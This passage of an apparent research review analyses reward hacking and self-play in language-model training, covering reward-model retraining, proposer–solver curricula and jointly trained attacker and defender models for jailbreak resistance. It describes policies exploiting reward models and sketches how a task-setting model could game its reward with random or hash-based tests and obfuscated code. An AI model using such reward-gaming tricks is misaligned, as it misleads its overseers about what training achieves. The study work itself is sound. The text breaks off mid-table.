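New human comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with different weights. Each pair's weight is the probability that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the same probability for the original policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. With enough data, this gives the best reward model for the current policy. Reweighting can't help with a behaviour that appears in none of the labelled pairs, however common it has become.

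At each retraining, the anchor of the KL penalty also moves to the latest policy. On a summarisation task, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to 73.6%. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6% on summarisation and from 66.1% to 69.5% on a chatbot task. The judge was the same large reward model that had labelled the training data, so these results do not show what happens when labels are wrong.

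Most of the gain over PPO may come from the moving anchor. In a single-seed ablation, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with a moving anchor and the original reward model had 67.5%, and the full method had 71.7%. The weights on the training pairs can explain little of the remaining four points, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. With that exponent, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only about 1.4% more. Win rates also showed no clear trend as the exponent rose from 0.001 to 0.03. Retraining may instead help because the second reward model makes different errors from the first, so exploits of the first stop working. Retraining with equal weights would test this.

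### Training both models at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains on mathematics problems with known answers and updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. Its new labels come from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference.

In a preliminary test, 96% of the responses this program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses because it often failed to parse unusual formats. Because accepted responses are usually correct, Cooper picks one from each problem's 16 sampled responses and has an assistant model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, repeating this until the program rejects the result. Cooper then trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version. The table gives average accuracy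 on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Frozen reward model | Math-Verify alone | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.9% | 38.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.2% | 42.7% |

The Qwen model's collapse may be worse than the table's 38.9% average suggests, because the five scores Hong and colleagues list for training with the frozen reward model average 29.2%. Around step 120 of that run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 while test accuracy collapsed. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5.

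Before training, the frozen reward model scored 89.4% on a benchmark of labelled answers, close to Cooper's reward model, which stayed at about 89.7% throughout. Such a benchmark barely distinguishes a reward model that a policy can exploit from one that remains reliable, because it doesn't contain the outputs a policy produces when trained to maximize reward.

Cooper beats Math-Verify alone by only about half a point, so most of its benefit over the frozen reward model may come from reliable labels produced outside the loop. Cooper also needs the policy to keep producing some correct answers. If the program accepts none of the responses to a problem, Cooper skips the reward model's update for that problem, even though the policy may be exploiting the reward model there.

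### Adding penalties during training

For tasks whose answers a program can't check, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) propose *Dynalize* in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. It keeps the reward model frozen and adds penalties as the policy learns undesirable behaviors. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looks for undesirable patterns in those that scored above average for their prompt, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the active penalties and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies. The method drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

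Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained for 200 steps on counselling replies and on short stories. Separate benchmarks, also scored by language models, rated the counselling from 1 to 6 and the stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
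| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model does not score. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

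Two other judge models confirmed the counselling result, but there were no human ratings. Quality still fell somewhat from its peak under Dynalize, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Dynalize makes the reward a moving target because penalties are added and dropped during training. This can create a cycle in which a habit disappears, its penalty is dropped, and the habit returns. In the creative-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be reintroduced at step 45. Keeping a list of retired penalties and occasionally checking for the habits they targeted would make relapses easier to catch.

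### Whether hacking disappears or moves

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining could remove the habits that Dynalize had found. They built about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the roughly 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected response triggered at least one. When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, benchmark quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With this reward model, Dynalize found mostly different penalties from before. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it again did not reveal the problem.

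This is direct evidence that hacking can move, but it covers one retraining on one task. The new labels came from the penalties and the old reward model, not from people. A response counted as preferred only if the old reward model scored it in the top quarter, so the new model could inherit errors that no penalty covered.

The KL penalty partly determines how quickly repeated retraining removes exploits. Suppose a policy can write an honest answer worth 1.5 or use one of two tricks, each worth 1.0, and all three are equally likely under the reference policy. The reward model scores the honest answer correctly but gives the first trick 2.0 and the second 1.6. With a KL coefficient of $\tau = 0.05$, the best policy uses the first trick more than 99.9% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 outputs will probably contain no example of the second. Retraining with accurate labels corrects the first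 trick's score, but the policy then uses the second trick 88% of the time, so it takes another round to reach honest answers.

At $\tau = 0.5$, about a quarter of the first batch uses the second trick, so one retraining can correct both tricks. But the strong penalty limits honest answers to 58%, compared with more than 99.9% at $\tau = 0.05$ after two rounds. Developers could get the benefits of both settings by collecting comparisons from a more varied policy than the one they ship.

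*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such jumps for general sequences of decisions and proves that an entropy bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it somewhat reduces performance. Without such a bonus or a KL penalty, patching one exploit can therefore make the policy jump to the behaviour with the next-highest reward.

More rounds of retraining won't help if the raters also fail to notice a trick. If they rate the second trick at 1.6, retraining leaves its score unchanged, and the policy keeps using it with no visible error in the loop. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because a single score compresses many qualities and gives the same value to answers that differ in ways people care about. A sound proof and a fabricated one may look identical to a rater who checks only the conclusion.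 Retraining can remove the exploits that raters catch, but the policy can then concentrate on the rest.

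## What happens when one model sets the tasks another is scored on?

As a solver learns, the tasks that gave the proposer the most reward soon give it less, so the proposer has to find new ones. This can produce a curriculum that gets harder as the solver improves, but it can also favour tasks that stay difficult because the solver can't learn anything from them.

### Two ways to score a task

In Absolute Zero, each task involves a Python program, an input and an output. For most tasks, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on that input to produce the output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct a program from examples, and Python checks its answer. The proposer receives a reward of $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts the solver gets right, and no reward if $s$ is 0 or 1.

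In R-Zero, the proposer writes mathematics questions, and no program checks the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and $p$ is the share of those answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac12|$, less a deduction for near-duplicate questions.

In each round of R-Zero, the proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. The proposer's target therefore changes only between rounds, whereas in Absolute Zero it changes at every update.

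Both formulas use difficulty as a stand-in for how much the solver would learn. Huang and colleagues justify theirs with a lower bound on the solver's distance from the best policy. The bound is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of the solver's reward, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. But the variance is just as large for a question that the solver can only guess at, with an even chance of being right. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to models that use tools on images, similarly objects that the score captures only how uncertain the solver is.

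Training the proposer contributed only part of the gain in Absolute Zero. Zhao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and prompted the proposer to write tasks, the score still reached 45.4. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the Absolute Zero reward to peak at a solve rate of one half, as in R-Zero, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

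### R-Zero's scores by round

The table gives R-Zero's average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, and the larger models peak later. For the 4B model, Huang and colleagues report that questions from an untrained proposer raised the score to 44.4, so training the proposer added another 3.7 points in round one. All three models stay above their starting scores. Four rounds are too few to tell a lasting decline from an oscillation, especially since the 1.7B model recovered slightly in the last round.

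The questions got harder each round. According to GPT-4o, the solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. The training labels, which are the solver's most common answers, also got worse, with 79% correct in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three. When the most common answer is wrong, training rewards the solver for giving it. The solver showed little clear progress on a fixed set of questions. On the second round's questions, the untrained model scored 52.5% and the solver from round three scored 53.5%, but each set had only 200 questions, so chance could hide a gain of several points.

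Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain the decline. In a separate check by Gemini, the 0.6B model peaked when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies the model's biases.

R-Zero was less stable when one network both set the tasks and solved them. Label accuracy in round one was 63%, compared with 71% for separate networks, and the 4B model's score peaked at 47.3 in that round and fell to 43.9 by round four. Absolute Zero also uses one network, but it gets its labels by running Python code, so a shared bias cannot corrupt them in the same way.

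### The proposer's best solve rate

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to plant bugs in real code repositories and to repair them. As proposer, the model submits a bug, a script that runs the tests and a change that weakens existing tests to hide the bug. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that the tests pass before the bug goes in and that some fail afterwards. The solver then makes eight attempts at a repair. The proposer's reward is −1 if the checks fail and otherwise

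$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule seems to favour a solve rate just above zero. But $s$ comes from only eight attempts, and a bug that the solver fixes 1% of the time will usually show no successes and earn −0.8. If $p$ is now the true solve rate, the proposer's expected reward is

$$R(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{8-k}\; r(k/8).$$

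The sum has a short form. On average, $1 - 1.8\,s$ equals $1 - 1.8\,p$, and it already gives the correct −0.8 when all eight attempts succeed. When all eight fail, it gives 1 instead of −0.8, so we subtract 1.8 times the probability of eight failures:

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,\big[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\big].$$

| True solve rate | Chance of eight failures | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | −0.68 |
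| 10% | 43% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 80% | almost 0 | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2. The exact maximum is at 0.257, but 0.2 gives nearly the same reward. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the best rate, because it changes only the factor 1.8. With a penalty of zero, the formula becomes the Absolute Zero rule, so the proposer's best rate under that rule is the same if the solver makes eight attempts. With 16 attempts, the best rate falls to 0.17.

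### Difficulty that teaches nothing

A proposer with enough freedom can hold the solve rate near this optimum whatever the solver does. The simplest method that Wei and colleagues describe is a test that passes at random at the desired rate. If the developers require deterministic tests, the proposer can base the result on a hash, a scrambled number computed from the solver's code. Each distinct repair then passes or fails consistently but unpredictably. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can put the random failure into the program itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so the solver can't find it.

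Another strategy is for the proposer to increase difficulty in only one way. It could set multiplication problems with ever longer numbers, or chain moderately hard problems together so that the solver has to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 90% of the time, it solves a chain of 13 about 25% of the time. If practice raises its accuracy to 99% per problem, a chain of 135 brings the solve rate back to about 25%. The solver gets better at one skill, but each further gain is smaller, and the tasks cover no others.

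The random test produces a Nash equilibrium. Every repair has the same chance of passing, so any solver policy is a best response, and the proposer's reward is already at its maximum. The solve rate stays near 26% and the proposer's reward near 0.37. A good curriculum would also keep both values flat, because its tasks would get harder as fast as the solver improved.

Developers could distinguish a good curriculum from random tests by giving the new tasks to old solvers, which would do worse on a good curriculum but equally well on random tests. This check would miss a task-setter that only raises difficulty by lengthening chains, because old solvers do worse on longer chains too. Detecting that requires a benchmark from outside the training loop or a measure of task variety.

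Training can favour tasks that don't change the solver, even if the proposer's updates count only the current reward. Suppose a proposer starts with equal numbers of learnable and random bugs, and each bug has a solve rate of 26% and earns the proposer a reward of 0.37. Once the solver can fix the learnable bugs 80% of the time, their reward falls to −0.44, while the reward for random bugs stays at 0.37. The next update therefore makes random bugs more common. This resembles steering because the tasks that remain are those that don't change the solver, even though the proposer's objective has no term for the solver's learning.

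These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a highly capable proposer might not find the best ones unless it is aware of its training setting. In their runs, a 32-billion-parameter model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. They recommend grounding tasks in large and varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions, rather than letting the game run to its equilibrium.

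Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw something like the difficulty dial in practice. Their solver tries to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each unsolved target, the proposer writes a simpler related theorem. When its reward depended only on the solve rate, the proposer began writing long theorems whose conclusions had many clauses joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets. The solver had more theorems to train on than before but proved fewer targets.

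As a remedy, Bailey and colleagues added a *guide*, a frozen model that scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the target. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. With the guide, the theorems stayed about as long and as complex as the targets.

### Self-agreement and truth

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stability depends more on the reward or on a filter that decides which tasks enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on two tasks. In the coding task, the solver predicts the output of a Python program. The second task has the same form but uses a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer.

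They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** A *grounded* reward compares each answer with the output of the program. A *self-agreement* reward is the share of the solver's 16 answers that match it.
- **The proposer's reward.** It is one minus the solver's success rate. The grounded version measures success against the program's real output, and the ungrounded version against the output that the proposer claims.
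- **The filter.** On the coding task, it admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, every readable task enters training.

The table shows the accuracy of the seven configurations after training. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Coding | Artificial language |
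|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Self-agreement fails because it rewards any consensus, even a wrong one. If 12 of 16 answers agree on a wrong output, each earns 0.75, while a lone correct answer earns 0.06. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns the same reward of 1, so the solver stops learning on that task.

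Pu and colleagues measure the gap between the solver's self-agreement reward and its true accuracy. In the unfiltered coding runs, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong. With the filter on and neither reward grounded, the gap stayed much smaller. An agreement reward can work on well-defined programs if the solver's most common answer is usually right.

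A grounded solver reward failed on coding for a different reason. The unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random hashing, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, so comparing an answer with the output of one run gave little information. In the artificial language, which has no ambiguous outputs, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near the baseline.

Pu and colleagues also report that, without the filter, a grounded proposer made a self-agreement solver collapse sooner on coding. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and suggest that clean, well-structured programs make it easier for the solver to agree with itself. They base this on two training runs that both ended near zero. On the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the paradox applies only to how quickly the solver collapsed on coding.

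### How much leakage training can tolerate

To find out how strict the filter has to be, Pu and colleagues let each rejected coding task through with probability $\varepsilon$ (a leak rate here, not the sensitivity from the theory of retraining). Neither reward in these runs was grounded. Raising the leak rate from 0 to 0.05 increased the gap between self-agreement and truth from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20 but only 0.004 at 0.40. A broader average that included other tasks hid this collapse, because it didn't fall below its starting value until the leak rate reached 0.70.

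The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and how often the proposer's programs fail the check. If half of the programs fail, a leak rate of 0.40 makes 29% of the admitted tasks bad. If nine in ten fail, the same leak rate makes 78% of them bad. The threshold therefore depends on the proposer, and it can shift during a run if bad tasks earn high rewards.

One result makes the exact thresholds uncertain. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps, then allowed a leak rate of 0.05. Accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the filter stayed strict. Yet the run that leaked at 0.05 from the start averaged 0.668 late in training. Either the timing matters in a way the paper doesn't explain, or results vary widely between such runs.

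### Filtering or outside truth?

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability is limited by filtering, not reward design. The coding results fit this well, since all three filtered runs learned and all four unfiltered runs collapsed. But the filter works by running the program, which establishes that a right answer exists without revealing it. When neither reward is grounded, the filter is the only source of outside truth in the loop. The experiment therefore compares bringing in outside truth through the filter with bringing it in through the reward, and does not show that filtering could replace outside truth.

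R-Zero selects questions by how much the solver's answers agree with each other, so its filter has no external check on correctness. The filter helps, since removing it lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and its general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. Even with the filter, label accuracy fell every round and scores eventually declined. A direct test would add an agreement filter to Pu and colleagues' coding task and compare it with a filter that rejects the same share of programs at random.

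On the artificial language, the reward mattered more than Pu and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Without the filter, accuracy was 0.50 and 0.58 when the solver's reward was grounded, but 0.38 and 0.18 when it was not. The fully grounded run scored 0.50 without the filter and 0.61 with it, although they argue that the filter is redundant for a grounded solver here because every output is already unambiguous. The filter for this language also rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero, which may explain some of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, because the test had only 150 problems and each score has a standard error of about 0.04.

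The claim that no reward is sufficient is also based on a narrow set of rewards. In every configuration, the proposer received the highest reward for tasks that the solver never solved, including tasks with no definite answer. The experiment did not test the Absolute Zero rule, which gives zero reward for those tasks. That rule might not prevent the collapse, because it would still reward a task that the solver gets right by chance a quarter of the time.

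Other studies support a weaker version of the claim, that the exact form of the proposer's reward matters little once a program checks the tasks. The effects in Absolute Zero were small, and Wei and colleagues found that a proposer rewarded only for passing the automatic checks did almost as well as one whose reward also depended on the solve rate. They suspect that a solve rate measured over eight attempts is too noisy. At a solve rate of 26%, the best for the proposer's reward, about one good bug in eleven goes unsolved in all eight attempts and is penalized as if it were impossible.

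A filter for valid tasks can't ensure that they are worth learning or even predictable. A program that returns one of two values at random passes a two-run check half the time. A deterministic program can scramble its input through thousands of arithmetic steps and return the remainder after division by four. A solver that can't trace the steps will guess correctly about 25% of the time, which is close to the rate that gives the task-setter the most reward under the Absolute Zero rule with eight attempts. Lean also accepted the proofs of the bloated theorems in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues.

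### Solvers that stop varying

The proposer's reward depends on variation in the solver's answers to the same task. Suppose two solvers both average 25% accuracy, but the first has a 25% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per task, the Absolute Zero rule gives the first solver's proposer an average reward of 0.65. The second solver's proposer gets no reward because every task has a solve rate of zero or one, so it has no signal about which tasks to write.

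Bailey and colleagues first trained the solver with CISPO, a common type of algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. The solver's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly. Solve rates clustered at zero and one, the proposer stopped learning, and self-play did no better than ordinary CISPO training on the targets alone. When they instead trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half, its entropy stayed stable and the proposer learned to write theorems with a range of solve rates.

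Freezing the proposer can also slow the loss of entropy. Chae and colleagues found that a 3B model trained with Absolute Zero kept more entropy when they stopped updating it in the proposer role. They suggest that training one network in both roles doubles the pressure on it, so the benefit may come from fewer updates rather than from a stationary proposer. Freezing has a drawback in longer runs. In the theorem-proving experiment, the solver soon mastered what a frozen proposer could write, and the number of useful new theorems fell. The frozen proposer still beat training without self-play, but it did worse than a trained proposer, even one without the guide.

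### What longer runs achieved

Learning can stall even when training is stable. With the strict filter and both rewards grounded, Pu and colleagues saw fast learning for about 160 steps, slower gains from replaying old tasks until about step 440, and then stagnation. Late in the strictly filtered run without grounded rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. Admitting more invalid tasks didn't help, and the researchers suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

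Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for 200 rounds, always directing the proposer towards targets that the solver had not yet proved. Self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which they estimate their best ordinary reinforcement learning would plateau. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. This is a large gain for a small model, but it took about 1,900 outputs per target, including those spent on the proposer's theorems. The score also counts every target proved at any point in training, so it doesn't measure performance on new theorems.

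The choice of targets contributed more to this result than the guide did. Removing the guide lowered the estimated plateau from 67.1% to 65.5% of targets, a drop not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the estimates. When the unsolved targets were also removed from the proposer's prompt, the proposer produced many difficult theorems, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

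It is less clear whether self-play teaches abilities the original model lacked. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models with their base models on code and mathematics problems. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up when given many attempts, which suggests training mainly made existing solutions more likely. In the theorem-proving experiment, self-play proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove. Self-play had generated 8 million outputs by then, twice as many as the ordinary run, so the extra attempts may account for some of those proofs.

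## Does training an attacker and a defender together reach an equilibrium?

Developers usually look for prompts that draw harmful replies from a model, train the model to resist them, and repeat. Each collection of attacks goes out of date as the model changes. Liu and colleagues instead train the attacker and the defender together using Self-RedTeam, a method they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of their game is safe against every prompt, but this does not establish that training reaches an equilibrium.

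### One model in two roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker receives a plainly worded request, called the seed, and rewrites it. It should make a harmful seed look less harmful while keeping its intent, and make a benign seed look suspicious while keeping it benign. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Without the benign seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

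A frozen judge, WildGuard-7B, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses $a$ depending on whether its reply is harmless, and gains or loses $b$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total reward.

| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
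|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $a + b$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $a - b$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-a - b$ |
| Benign | Harmless answer | $a + b$ |
| Benign | Refusal | $a - b$ |
| Benign | Harmful answer | $b - a$ |

The bonuses for correct formatting and for keeping the seed's intent lie outside this zero-sum core.

Because the roles have opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise each role's advantages separately, which they found critical. Suppose every exchange is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the defender wins 90% of the time. If training pooled the two roles, the average reward would be zero. Nine in ten of the attacker's outputs would have an advantage of −1, so most updates would push the attacker away from what it had just written. If the attacker's rewards are instead normalised using its own average of −0.8 and standard deviation of 0.6, a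 failed attack has an advantage of only −0.33 and a successful one 3. The attacker therefore learns mainly from its rare successes, and the defender likewise learns mainly from its rare failures.

### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a simplified game in which an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe reply earns between 0 and 1. A defender that refuses everything averages 0 against any attacker, so at a Nash equilibrium the defender must average at least 0. The attacker can't gain at equilibrium by switching to a single prompt and sending it every time, so no prompt earns the defender less than its equilibrium average, which is at least 0. An unsafe reply would earn −1, so the defender replies safely to every prompt.

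Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training converges to one. In theory, good learning rules can cycle in zero-sum games rather than converge. "Safe" also means only that the judge calls the reply safe. If the judge mistakes some kind of harmful reply for a harmless one, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so the error doesn't show up in either role's reward.

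The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the proof limits only the average reward for each prompt. Suppose the average reward at equilibrium is 0 and the attacker never sends a particular prompt. The defender could answer that prompt harmfully half the time and perfectly the other half, for an average of 0, and neither player could gain by changing strategy.

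The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. According to the table, a defender that refuses everything always earns at least $a - b$, and a harmful answer earns at most $b - a$. The argument therefore still works if $a > b$. If $a = b$, refusing a prompt that the judge considers benign earns as much as answering it harmfully.

Liu and colleagues treat the bonuses as approximate constraints on which policies are allowed, and write that the theorem then applies "verbatim". But one of their example constraints is that the defender must not refuse benign requests, and the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything. The proof would instead need a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones harmlessly. Such a defender exists only if the two kinds of prompt can be told apart from their text, and the attacker's task is to make that difficult.

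### Training one side or both

Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training an attacker against a fixed defender. They used GPT-4o to classify about 250 attacks from the end of each run by main tactic, from a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In joint training, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of attacks, although the three most common together made up 82%.

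An attacker's best response to a fixed defender is to repeat whichever tactic works most often. If the defender is also learning, a tactic loses value as it becomes common, so the attacker has reason to vary its tactics. But variety at the end of a run isn't evidence of convergence, because the attacker could have been cycling through tactics throughout. Plotting each tactic's share over the whole run would show whether it was.

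The table compares the defender with a model trained on fixed prompts alone, using results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first four rows show how often adversarial prompts led to a harmful reply. Both methods also included supervised training on ordinary answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed prompts | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
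| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

The advantage of joint training was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the four attack benchmarks, it exceeded three percentage points only on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. Without the supervised practice, joint training had a larger advantage on most attack benchmarks for the Qwen models, but both methods reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Joint training also used 50% more training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from an opponent that adapts.

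Liu and colleagues also tested three attack methods that adapt to the model under attack. On the 14B model, joint training lowered the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines one prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves a population of prompts, from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, fell from 76% to 66%, but that is a difference of only five requests out of 50. All three tests compare the trained model with the original, so they don't show whether joint training protects against adaptive attacks better than training on fixed prompts does.

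The gains don't seem to come from exploiting the training judge. Separate judges, including GPT-4o, scored the adaptive attacks. When a different guard model, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training rewards for the 7B model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, as scored by WildGuard, fell from 86.4% to 44.1%. Training with WildGuard's rewards lowered it to 48.9%. These checks make overfitting to one judge unlikely, but they can't rule out errors that all the judges share.

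According to the theorem, if any prompt draws an unsafe reply, the two policies have not reached the equilibrium it describes, apart from the exception for sampled replies. The 14B model still answered 37.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks harmfully, so training had not reached that equilibrium. It may have been close to an equilibrium of the game actually played, in which the attacker can only rewrite seeds and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, but the theorem does not guarantee safety at that equilibrium.

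Liu and colleagues report that the defender's harmlessness win rate settled near 100% during training, which they take as a sign that the defender was approaching the safe region. A weak attacker could produce the same curve. When the shared model was Llama-3.1-8B, its tendency to refuse carried over into the attacker role, and it declined to write 25% of the attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. The learning rate also fell throughout the run, to about a third of its initial value by the last step, and smaller steps alone can make policies appear to settle.

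### AdvGame and a different attacker reward

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that the attacker's reward should not be the negative of the defender's. Their method, AdvGame, trains the defender to deflect harmful requests by offering safe, related information. Suppose the judge gives the defender 9 points for a good deflection and 0 for either harmful compliance or gibberish. In a zero-sum game, the attacker scores as well by causing gibberish as by obtaining a harmful answer, and gibberish may be far easier to cause.

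AdvGame instead swaps the goals depending on whether the seed is harmful or benign. On a harmful seed, it rewards the defender for deflecting and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. On a benign seed, it rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for getting the defender to deflect. As a result, gibberish scores badly for both. The two roles use separate models, and the judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each alone.

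Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The KL penalty gives the defender a unique best reply to each seed and prompt, whatever the attacker's policy. Given those replies, the attacker's best policy is also unique. But this argument assumes that the defender knows the original seed, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and, as the paper acknowledges, has to infer the seed.

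This missing information can bring back the circling. Suppose the attacker has two wordings, X and Y, and either can carry a harmful or a benign request. If the defender complies with X and deflects Y, the attacker does best to put harmful requests in X and benign ones in Y. The defender should then deflect X and comply with Y, after which the attacker should swap the wordings. This is the same circling as in matching pennies. A strong enough KL penalty would stop it, but the uniqueness argument doesn't show that AdvGame's penalty is strong enough.

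The results are much better than Self-RedTeam's. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its first three columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of ordinary answers. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because Paulus and colleagues used a different evaluation judge from Liu and colleagues.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
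|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |
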